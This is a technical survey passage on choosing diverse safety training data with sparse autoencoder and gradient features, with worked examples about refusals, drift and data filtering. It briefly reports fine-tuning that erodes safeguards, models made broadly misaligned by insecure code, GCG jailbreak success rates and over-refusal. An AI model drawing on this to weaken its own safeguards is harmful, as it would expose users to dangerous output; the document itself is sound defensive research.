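Distances between hidden states or sentence embeddings can obscure a small difference in intent when the difference in subject is large. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, and people can describe many of these features in words. If one feature represents requests for a working attack, a developer can check whether any selected item activates it, however close that item is to others. This helps only if the SAE has learned such a feature, which is least certain for rare harms.

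### From a dense vector to active features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ that is almost all zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from $z$. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, use this version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

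$W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, so multiplying by it measures how far $x$ points in each feature's direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ active columns plus an offset $b$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many tokens, without anyone labelling the features. The SAE of Yang and colleagues has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at any token.

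To get one vector per item, a developer can take each feature's largest activation over the item's tokens, $g_f(x) = \max_t z_f(x, t)$. A feature counts as switched on if $g_f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and the coverage of a selected set $S$ is the number of features that at least one item switches on:

$$C(S) = \big|\{f : g_f(x) > \delta \text{ for some } x \in S\}\big|$$

Suppose request A is a harmless question about how phishing emails imitate banks. Request B asks for a working email of this kind, and request C is another harmless question, with more about banks and less about phishing than A. The feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\delta$ is 1.

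| Request | Phishing feature | Bank feature | Rare "working attack" feature | Cosine with A | Distance from A | New features after A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0 |

After selecting A, k-center would take C, because C is farther from A than B is. A rule that counts features would take B. But with $k = 2$, TopK would drop the rare feature because it is the weakest of the three, and B would then add nothing. A threshold of 3 would have the same effect.

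### Selecting items that add a feature

Yang and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary instruction data. Their first rule, GreedSelect, goes through the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest, adding any item that activates at least one feature not yet covered. If a pass ends before the budget is full, the rule clears the list of covered features and starts again on the remaining items.

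They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the selections and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey verifiable instructions, such as using a keyword three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions the model followed under IFEval's looser scoring. The Repr Filter baseline skips any item whose dense vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an item already selected.

| Selection | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
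| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repr Filter | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| GreedSelect | 44.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| All data | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

GreedSelect beats the dense filter in every column, but some of its advantage probably comes from sorting by length. Taking the longest instructions beats GreedSelect in one column and comes within 1.5 points of it in three others. The largest lead is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 37.5 instead of 44.9 for what appears to be the same experiment.

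The second rule, SimScale, adds an item if it activates less than 80% of the features already covered. As written, the rule accepts nearly every item once many features are covered, because no single item activates most of them. It would then mostly select the longest instructions, and its scores are indeed within three points of the longest-instruction baseline in all six columns.

Length is a particular concern for safety data. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and its number of active features. A one-line request for a nerve agent is therefore less likely to add a feature than a page of role-play on the same subject. GreedSelect also processes short requests last and may fill the budget before it reaches them.

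### Writing data for missing features

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate new data instead of selecting it from a pool. They use a language model to describe each feature from the ten passages that activate it most, and to rate the feature's relevance to the task. They then list the relevant features that are active in a large reference set but not in the training data. For each of these features, they generate texts and keep the ones that activate it.

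One of their tasks was detecting toxic user queries, for which they found 214 missing features and generated 200 texts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 7% for random guessing on this test.

| Data added | Score, % |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 |
| Texts for under-represented clusters of dense vectors | 45.6 |
| Texts for random SAE features | 50.6 |
| Texts for missing relevant features | 62.6 |

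Li and colleagues also trained reward models. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, accuracy rose from 51.9%, close to chance, to 75.6%. The best alternative method reached 70.3% with the same number of generated examples.

These are large gains from a few hundred texts. In another experiment on toxicity, Li and colleagues held the number of texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features that the texts covered. Scores rose with coverage, so the gains don't come only from having more data. However, a feature with a written description may be an easier target for a text generator than a cluster is. That advantage would not apply when selecting existing texts from a pool.

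The measure is also sensitive to the threshold $\delta$. The generated toxicity data covered 82% of the target features with $\delta = 0$ but 41% with $\delta = 2$.

Li and colleagues make a formal argument that clusters of dense vectors only approximate feature coverage. They assign each relevant feature $f$ to the cluster $\phi(f)$ that contains the most reference items with that feature. The cluster method then counts $f$ as covered if the new data have any item in $\phi(f)$, even one that doesn't switch $f$ on. If $M$ is the share of features that it wrongly counts as covered for this reason, and $E$ is the share on which it disagrees with the SAE count in either direction, then

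$$E \geq M \geq 0$$

while the SAE count has an error of zero. In the phishing example, A and B could fall in one cluster, so selecting A would cover the rare feature by the cluster count although only B switches it on.

The proof is correct, but the SAE count has no error only because Li and colleagues define true coverage as the SAE count. If they had defined it by clusters, SAE features would be the approximation by the same argument. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SAE features than the proposition is.

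### Broad and narrow features

In the methods so far, a feature is either covered or not, so a hundredth example counts for nothing. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, give further examples a diminishing value instead, and organise the features into a hierarchy. Their SAE has three nested levels of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 features, and each level must help rebuild the input without the finer ones. If $S_f$ is the set of items that activate a fine feature $f$, and $S_p$ the set for a broader feature $p$, the share of $f$ that lies inside $p$ is

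$$\text{cont}(f, p) = \frac{|S_f \cap S_p|}{|S_f|}$$

The method links each fine feature to the four broader ones with the highest shares and passes part of its activation up to them. An item about ransomware could then also count towards malware and, more weakly, towards computing. The method selects the set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\ell} \Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \omega_i \tilde{z}_{if} + \epsilon\Big)^{\gamma} - \epsilon^{\gamma}\Big]$$

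where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ holds the features new at level $\ell$, $\lambda_\ell$ is the weight of that level, $\tilde{z}_{if}$ is the activation after passing it up, $\omega_i$ is a weight for the item's quality, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the first unit of activation for a feature adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Rare features therefore get a strong preference.

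Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, and fine-tuned three models on them. Each score is an average over nine general benchmarks. MIG, the strongest competing method, uses a language model to tag every item.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| MIG | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
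| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

H-MSAE took 7 hours, compared with 37 for MIG. In a separate test on the smallest model, removing the quality weights lowered the average by 1.4 points, and not passing activations up the hierarchy lowered it by 0.9. Cui and colleagues didn't run their objective on dense embeddings, so it's hard to tell how much the sparse features contributed.

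The quality weights were introduced because rare or noisy examples can get high coverage gains, much like the outliers that k-center selects first. But a scorer built for general instruction data might rate short refusals as poor and so lower the weight of examples a developer wants to keep.

### Whose activations the SAE reads

An SAE's features depend on the vectors it learns to rebuild, and these needn't come from the model the developer wants to train.

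| Method | Vectors the SAE reads | Models trained on the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, last layer, each token | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Li and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer, each token | Llama 3 and 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B |
| Cui and colleagues | One Qwen3 8B embedding per conversation | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, Mistral 7B |

An SAE trained on the model's own activations can show which distinctions that model already makes. If the model represents two harms the same way, its SAE has no basis for giving them separate features. The features go out of date when the developer retrains the model. An SAE trained on a frozen encoder's output gives stable counts, but it can only distinguish harms that the encoder represents differently.

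It isn't clear that a model's own features are better than another model's for choosing data. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2 to detect toxicity, data based on Llama's features gave scores 1.6 to 5.1 points higher than data based on Qwen2's own.

### Whether a rare harm has a feature

None of these papers selects safety feedback from a pool, though Yang and colleagues name safety and preference data as future work. None of them tests whether rare harms get their own features either, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

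Failing to learn a rare feature raises an SAE's training loss only slightly. If leaving out a feature adds 4 to the squared error wherever it should be active, the average loss rises by 0.004 for a feature that should be active in one token per thousand, but by only 0.0000004 for one that should be active in one token per ten million. When the number of features is limited, splitting a common subject more finely lowers the loss more than learning the rare feature. Yang and colleagues also add a loss term that revives any feature that hasn't been active for ten million tokens. A feature for a very rare harm could go that long without being active, and training might then turn it into something else.

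If a harm has no feature of its own, a request for it still activates features for its parts, such as chemistry, heating and step-by-step instructions. If harmless items have already covered all of these, the request adds no coverage and the selection rule skips it, even though a random draw might have included it. Coverage can still be 100%, as it can when a written list omits a harm.

A developer can make an SAE more likely to learn a rare feature by training it on text with more examples of the relevant harm. Li and colleagues included conversations from HH-RLHF, which has red-team prompts, while Yang and colleagues used general web text. The developer can easily check the result by running 20 dangerous requests and 20 harmless counterparts through the SAE and looking for a feature that is active on most of the dangerous requests and few of the harmless ones.

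### Different runs, different features

One SAE may have a feature for a rare harm that another SAE lacks. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one-to-one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows the share of features recovered for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

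| SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that two SAEs share features. In one loosely matched pair, the small SAE's feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

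Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, and they also discuss earlier work on random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that these features still span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change with the seed carry little of the information needed for reconstruction. Features for rare harms also contribute little to reconstruction, so we suspect that many of them change with the seed too.

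A method that counts features can give different results for two SAEs even when their features span similar spaces. Suppose one SAE has two features that point along the axes of a plane, and another has two that point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both can reconstruct the items $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ exactly, so the distance between the reconstructed items is 2 in both. In the first SAE, $(2, 0)$ activates one feature and $(2, 2)$ activates both, so adding $(2, 2)$ to a dataset that contains only $(2, 0)$ raises the number of features covered from one to two. In the second SAE, $(2, 0)$ already activates both features, so adding $(2, 2)$ leaves the number at two.

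A developer can measure this by training several SAEs with different seeds, selecting data with each, and comparing the number of items from each harm category across the selections. This needn't take long. Cui and colleagues trained their SAE and encoded the pool in about five minutes once they had the embeddings.

### Features that don't matter for safety

A plain count gives every feature the same value. One feature that Li and colleagues examined responds to the word "According", and it counts as much as another that responds to questions about robbery. A rule that picks the item adding the most features will choose an item with three new formatting features over one with a single new feature for nerve agents.

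Li and colleagues avoid this by counting only features that GPT-4o-mini rates as relevant. Two people checked a sample of the features it chose for toxicity and agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were not, while the rest were unclear. They didn't check the features GPT-4o-mini rejected, so the results don't show how many relevant ones it missed. Features for rare harms may be especially easy to miss, because each description is based on the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly. If only two or three passages in the corpus are about the harm, the rest of the ten will be about something else.

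## Gradient features

Gradient features describe each item by how training on it would change the model. Two requests are similar if training on them would move the parameters in the same direction, even if they share no words or topic. This should suit a developer who wants the model to learn something new from every item in the budget. With safety data, however, the direction depends heavily on the response, and many dangerous requests get almost the same refusal.

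### From a training step to a dot product

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from one small training step on an item $z$. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\ell$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. To first order, the loss on another item $z'$ changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

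Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Suppose the gradients are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ and the learning rate is 0.01. Training on the first item lowers the loss on the second by about 0.04, which is 80% of the 0.05 reduction from training on the second item itself.

The argument for measuring diversity with gradients is that two items with the same gradient have the same effect on every other item, so training on both only lengthens the step. This holds for small steps from one set of parameters. The approximation also ignores interactions between items, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, so adding an exact duplicate doubles the estimated improvement.

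### Building the feature

The gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion coordinates, too many to store for every item. LESS reduces it in six steps.

1. Warm up the model. The developer needs gradients from several points in training, but the later points depend on data they haven't selected yet. LESS gets around this by training on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each.
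2. Train only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model. For Llama 2 7B this leaves 135 million trainable parameters, about 2% of the total.
3. Correct for the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of gradients $m$ by the square root of a running average of their squares $v$. LESS therefore replaces each candidate's gradient with the step Adam would take, $\Gamma(z) = m/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where both averages include the candidate's gradient.
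4. Multiply the result by a random matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s to get 8,192 numbers. This roughly preserves dot products. For unrelated items, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.01.
5. Scale the vector to length 1, so that dot products become cosines.
6. Add up the cosines over the four checkpoints, weighting each by its average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$.

The resulting score for a candidate $z$ and a target item $z'$ is

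$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The warm-up matters a lot. Training on data selected with gradients from the original model gave an average score of 46.2 across three general benchmarks, almost the same as training on random data (46.0). With the warm-up, the average was 49.3, or 47.8 when only one of the four checkpoints was used.

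LESS compares candidates with target items, but a diversity measure has to compare candidates with each other. To do this, a developer can multiply the normalized feature $\hat g_i(z)$ at each checkpoint $i$ by $\sqrt{\bar\eta_i}$ and concatenate the four results into one vector. The dot product of two such vectors is $\sum_i \bar\eta_i\, \hat g_i(z)\cdot\hat g_i(z')$, which any of the selection rules can use.

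However, the Adam correction needs a change when we use it to measure diversity. With Adam's usual settings, the running average in $\Gamma(z)$ gives a weight of 0.9 to the old average, which all candidates share, and 0.1 to the candidate's own gradient. If two candidates have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and the old average has length 0.3 and is perpendicular to both, we calculate that their features have a cosine of 0.88 instead of 0, ignoring the denominator. A shared component does little harm when ranking candidates against a target, but it makes the whole pool look less diverse. We would drop the old average from the numerator and keep the division by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$.

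### What it costs

Computing a hidden state takes one forward pass, while computing a gradient also takes a backward pass. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) notes that a backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. One gradient therefore takes the compute of about three forward passes, and gradients from four checkpoints take that of about twelve. The warm-up adds only about 0.6 of a forward pass per pool item, because it uses a small part of the pool.

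Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on one A100 GPU to compute the features for a pool of 270,000 items, or about 0.64 seconds per item. The features took up 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting items then took less than a minute, so a developer can try many selection rules once the features exist.

Computing gradients takes much less compute with a smaller model and a shorter backward pass. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and computed gradients only for its last four blocks, which let them process 939,343 items in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. But such a proxy model has its own safety training, so it may already refuse a request that the larger model answers. Its gradient for the refusal will then be small and may point in a different direction.

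### One refusal for many harms

In supervised fine-tuning, only the response tokens contribute to the loss. For one weight matrix in the model, the gradient is a sum over those tokens:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If there is only one token, the cosine between two items' gradients splits into a product:

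$$\cos(G, G') = \cos(\delta, \delta')\cos(a, a')$$

The prompt affects the gradient mainly through $a$, and the response mainly through $\delta$. As an example, a toy model picks the first word of its response from four options. For every prompt, it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, "Sure" 0.7, "Nerve" 0.1 and "Insults" 0.1. At the output layer, $\delta$ is this list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the word in the training response. If that word is "Sorry", then $\delta = (-0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$. We chose the cosines between inputs for illustration.

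| Two training items | Cosine of inputs | Cosine of errors $\delta$ | Cosine of gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for insults and for a nerve agent, both refused with "Sorry" | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The same requests, with refusals that start "Insults" and "Nerve" | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| One request for insults, included twice with those two openings | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A harmless phishing question answered with "Sure", and a dangerous one refused with "Sorry" | 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

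When both get a stock refusal, the requests for insults and for a nerve agent have nearly the same gradient. A pool of 1,000 refused requests would have a Vendi Score of 2.8 if every pair had a cosine of 0.90, and about 370 if every pair had a cosine of 0.22. A developer who selects for gradient diversity would therefore take a few refusals from the pool with the higher cosine and use the rest of the budget for other kinds of data, so the nerve agent request would be included only by chance.

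Varied responses separate the items, but they also make two copies of one request look much more different than two separate harms with the same refusal, as the third row shows. If a developer has a language model reword the refusals at random, the measured diversity will rise even though the data covers no new harms. The responses should vary with the harm, for example by explaining the particular danger and offering safe information about the subject. Policy-based responses like those in STAR-1 may do this.

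Gradients separate the matched pair in the last row, which a sentence encoder would probably place close together. K-center would therefore treat the two examples as far apart. The log-determinant, however, depends on the square of their cosine, so it would treat −0.67 like +0.67 and count the examples as partly redundant. Using $(1 + \cos)/2$ as the similarity avoids this.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured part of this pattern by computing gradients for Llama 2 7B Chat during safety training. The gradients of harmful prompts with refusals were very similar to each other and lay mostly along a few directions. The gradients of ordinary harmless prompts, and of harmless prompts that sound risky, varied much more. When the team paired the risky-sounding prompts with refusals instead of helpful answers, their gradients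 became more similar to those of the harmful prompts. Only the responses had changed, so they must have caused the increase in similarity.

They don't compare stock refusals with varied ones on the same harmful prompts, and they don't break the similarity down by harm. So there is good evidence that refusals have similar gradients, but the separation in the second row of the table is still only a prediction.

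*Safety at One Shot* (2026) and *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) go further and report that one refusal example captures most of the gradient of a whole safety batch. Their measure checks whether the main directions in each layer's gradient overlap:

$$\frac{\|U_{\text{single}}^\top U_{\text{batch}}\|_F^2}{\min(\text{rank } U_{\text{single}},\, \text{rank } U_{\text{batch}})}$$

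The columns of each $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions. The score is 1 when the smaller set of directions lies entirely inside the larger. It ignores how strong each direction is, so it can be high even when a weaker, harm-specific part of the gradient differs.

Refusals are also very uniform in practice. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) classifies a response as a refusal if it contains any of ten fixed phrases, such as "i'm sorry" or "i cannot".

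We think the collapse is accurate for refusing in general but not for knowing when to refuse. If training the model to refuse insults also teaches it to refuse requests about nerve agents, the developer doesn't need examples of both, and *Safety at One Shot* does report restoring lost safeguards with a single example. But the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts with refusals suggests that the same training step also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. To learn which requests about nerve agents to refuse, especially when they are disguised, the model probably needs examples about nerve agents and related chemistry. Recomputing the gradients later in training may help, because they would reflect that need more clearly once the model had learned the stock refusal and its remaining errors differed between harms.

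### Length and magnitude

Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of a response, and found that short responses have gradients with larger norms. If every token's gradient has the same norm and they are all perpendicular, the norm of the average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens. A 16-token refusal would then have a gradient norm four times that of a 256-token answer. Without normalization, adding the refusal would multiply the determinant by a factor 16 times as large as adding the answer would, other things equal, so a log-determinant rule would select mostly short refusals. In LESS, ranking by raw dot products also favoured short items, and it gave markedly worse models.

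Normalization removes this bias but also discards useful information. In the toy model, suppose one dangerous request already gets "Sorry" with a probability of 0.97, and the other three words get 0.01 each. Its error vector is 1/33 as long as that of a request that gets "Sorry" with a probability of 0.1. Scaling gives both vectors length 1, so the rule no longer takes into account that the model has much more to learn from the second request. An item the model handles almost perfectly can even look novel because of the direction of its tiny remaining error.

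A developer can normalize the vectors and restore the lost information as a separate score. In the kernel $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$, the similarity $K_{ij}$ would come from normalized gradients, and $q_i$ could be the item's average loss. Loss is a better choice than gradient norm because it doesn't shrink just because a response is longer. Loss can still be high for garbled text, so someone should read the items with the highest scores.

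### The gradient of a preference pair

LESS and the safety methods below use supervised losses. For a preference pair, the DPO gradient combines both responses. If $G_w$ and $G_l$ are the gradients of the negative log-probability of the preferred and the rejected response, then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l))\big)\,(G_w - G_l)$$

The weight in front of the difference falls as the model learns to order the pair. Normalizing the vector removes this weight and leaves only the direction of $G_w - G_l$. As with preference directions, swapping the labels reverses the vector's sign, so a log-determinant with a plain dot product selects the same pairs before and after labelling. Mixing in Adam's running average would break this symmetry.

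The rejected responses should reduce the collapse. Suppose the gradients of the refusals in two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and those of the harmful answers have a cosine similarity of 0.2. If all four gradients have the same length and each refusal gradient is perpendicular to each answer gradient, the pair gradients have a cosine similarity of $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$.

DPO adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so longer responses now contribute more to the gradient. With perpendicular token gradients, a 144-token harmful answer has a gradient three times as long as that of a 16-token refusal. The cosine in the example then falls to $(0.9 + 9 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.27$. The lower cosine is helpful if the harmful answers differ because they involve different harms. But if one harmful answer is a numbered list and the other is a story, the measured diversity could mostly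 reflect format. We haven't found a study that tests DPO gradients for selecting diverse safety pairs.

### Closeness to a target

The same features can serve two different aims. LESS selects for closeness: it takes a few examples of a skill and ranks the pool by similarity to them. The formula for influence has no penalty for repeats, so near-copies of one good item can take up much of the budget. A diversity rule penalizes repeats but has no target, so it can spend the budget on items that have nothing to do with safety. (G-Vendi, the Vendi Score computed on gradients, is one such measure.)

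Two examples can also have similar gradients without sharing a subject. For a question-answering example in Bengali, LESS picked an English example with a similar task. This is useful for teaching a skill, but if the target is a refusal about nerve agents, the closest examples may be refusals about any subject.

How the target examples are combined also affects how much rare harms count in the selection. If a developer averages the gradients of 500 safety examples and five of them are about weapons, those five contribute about 1% of the average. LESS instead computes an average for each subtask and scores a candidate by its highest similarity to any of these averages. A developer could treat each harm as a subtask, so that a candidate close to the weapons examples scores well even if such examples are rare. But scores for some harms may be higher across the whole pool, so that candidates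 for those harms take most of the places. Ranking candidates separately within each harm would be safer.

The target gradient can also represent a skill to protect. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, average the gradients of 300 to 500 general-knowledge items and look for domain data whose gradients are perpendicular to that average. They point out that you can't tell from a gradient's length whether an item would damage the protected skill, because a moderate gradient in the opposite direction can do more harm than a large perpendicular one. They again use a single average, so an item's gradient could be perpendicular to it and still oppose those of a few protected examples.

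### SAFE-DRIFT

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, compare closeness and diversity with a rule that limits side effects. The developer supplies a target task, a pool of training data, and a set of reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Drift is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change, over the reference prompts. For a small update $\Delta\theta$ it is approximately

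$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information, averages the outer products of the model's gradients on its own outputs to those prompts. With limits on both drift and the size of the update, the best update points along

$$-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the target task and $\alpha$ depends on the drift limit. Suppose a movement in one direction causes 25 times as much drift as the same movement in another, with $F = \text{diag}(25, 1)$, $g = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The update then moves 13 times as far in the cheap direction. SAFE-DRIFT greedily selects items whose combined step comes close to this update. Without a drift limit, it would simply follow the target gradient, as LESS does.

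Jung and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 15% of a coding pool and 25% of a medical pool. LESS, SAFE-DRIFT and the gradient-clustering baseline, Prismatic Synthesis, all start from gradients of the candidates. Prismatic Synthesis samples from clusters with few items. The table shows changes in score, averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Random | LESS | Gradient clustering | SAFE-DRIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
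| Coding pool: coding, target | +0.136 | +0.116 | +0.118 | +0.132 |
| Coding pool: stereotypes (closer to 0 is better) | +0.54 | +1.00 | +1.01 | +0.15 |
| Medical pool: medical questions, target | +0.033 | +0.021 | +0.027 | +0.015 |
| Medical pool: truthfulness | −0.069 | −0.062 | −0.080 | −0.038 |
| Medical pool: answers to questions that test bias | −0.026 | +0.014 | −0.071 | +0.007 |

SAFE-DRIFT best preserved truthfulness, but its gain on medical questions was less than half that of random selection. Its lead on stereotypes is uncertain because the standard deviations range from 0.5 to 0.7. Random selection beat both LESS and gradient clustering on the two target tasks, so gradient features don't guarantee an improvement over random selection.

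The paper's theory predicts that diversity can be safer than closeness when the target gradient points in directions that cause a lot of drift. By Jung and colleagues' measure, this overlap was greatest in the medical pool, where it affected 77% of candidates. Yet gradient clustering did worse than LESS there on truthfulness and bias. This result comes from only one pool, and Prismatic Synthesis was designed for generating data, so other diversity rules might do better. In the emotional support and instruction following settings, clustering again preserved general knowledge less well than LESS.

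None of the four settings tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Using SAFE-DRIFT for that would require reference prompts about each harm, and a limit on average drift may still fail to preserve refusals for rare harms. Suppose 1% of the reference prompts are about nerve agents, and the model always refuses them. An average drift of 0.02 could come entirely from those prompts, with a KL divergence of 2 on each. That's enough to raise the probability of a harmful answer from 0 to 0.86. A separate limit for each severe harm would prevent this.

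### Tracing lost safety to training data

Several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safeguards. Reddy and colleagues use gradients to find the items responsible. In each layer, they compress the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix and approximate it by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two items is

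$$\sum_{\text{layers}} (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$$

This has the same form as the product in the toy example, with one factor for the errors and one for the inputs.

They first tested the method on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the 6,000 insecure programs in the training data with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, scoring each program by its gradient similarity to harmful answers that the misaligned model gave to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one (50% is chance) 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. So gradients can link data and behaviour that have no subject in common, but the link isn't reliable across models. The gradients also came from models that had already become misaligned, which a developer selecting data in advance wouldn't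 have.

For a practical test, Reddy and colleagues scored every item in Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, by its similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF. They removed the 20% of items with the highest similarity and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate for GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string to a harmful prompt.

| Model | All data, % | 20% removed by a language-model judge, % | 20% removed by gradients, % |
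| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradient filter beat the judge on all three models, although the gradients came from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. It removed between 7.9% and 19.4% of each of three similar-looking maths subsets, while the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6%. The gradient filter tended to remove maths items with failed code execution, and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that these features cause the damage.

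Attacks still succeeded at least 30% of the time, so the filter removes only part of the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also found a partial benefit in one setting, where avoiding the items whose gradients conflict most with safety cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 83% to 54%, but ordinary drift was enough to disrupt refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Even if the first steps avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can turn later steps towards them, which a filter based on first-order gradients can't detect.

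Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters and compared each item with the cluster centres, which may keep some rare harms from being averaged out. They also suggest using SafeRLHF's harm labels to filter for one harm at a time, such as danger to public health. We think this would be a useful test for severe harms, because a filter that lowers the overall rate of unsafe responses might leave the rate for weapons unchanged.

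### DualSelect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, select safety examples to protect a model while a developer fine-tunes it for another task. Their method, DualSelect, looks for examples that the task data would damage most. For a safety example $j$ with loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ and gradient $g_j$, and an average task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$, the score is

$$a_j = \mathcal{L}_j - c\,\cos(g_j, g_{\text{task}})$$

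where $c$ is a positive constant. A negative cosine means that the task update would raise the loss on the safety example, so it increases the score. The loss term restores some of the information that normalization discards. At the start of each epoch, DualSelect takes the top 10% of the safety pool. It then favours task items whose gradients agree with the selected safety examples, keeping 90% of the task's response tokens, and adds a fraction of the safety gradient to every update.

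In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues kept the selected task items fixed and changed only how they chose the safety examples. The score is the average rate, across two safety test sets, at which a judge preferred the model's responses to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

| Choice of safety examples | Safety score, % |
| --- | --- |
| Random, chosen once | 80.8 |
| Random, refreshed during training | 81.7 |
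| Highest loss, chosen once | 82.9 |
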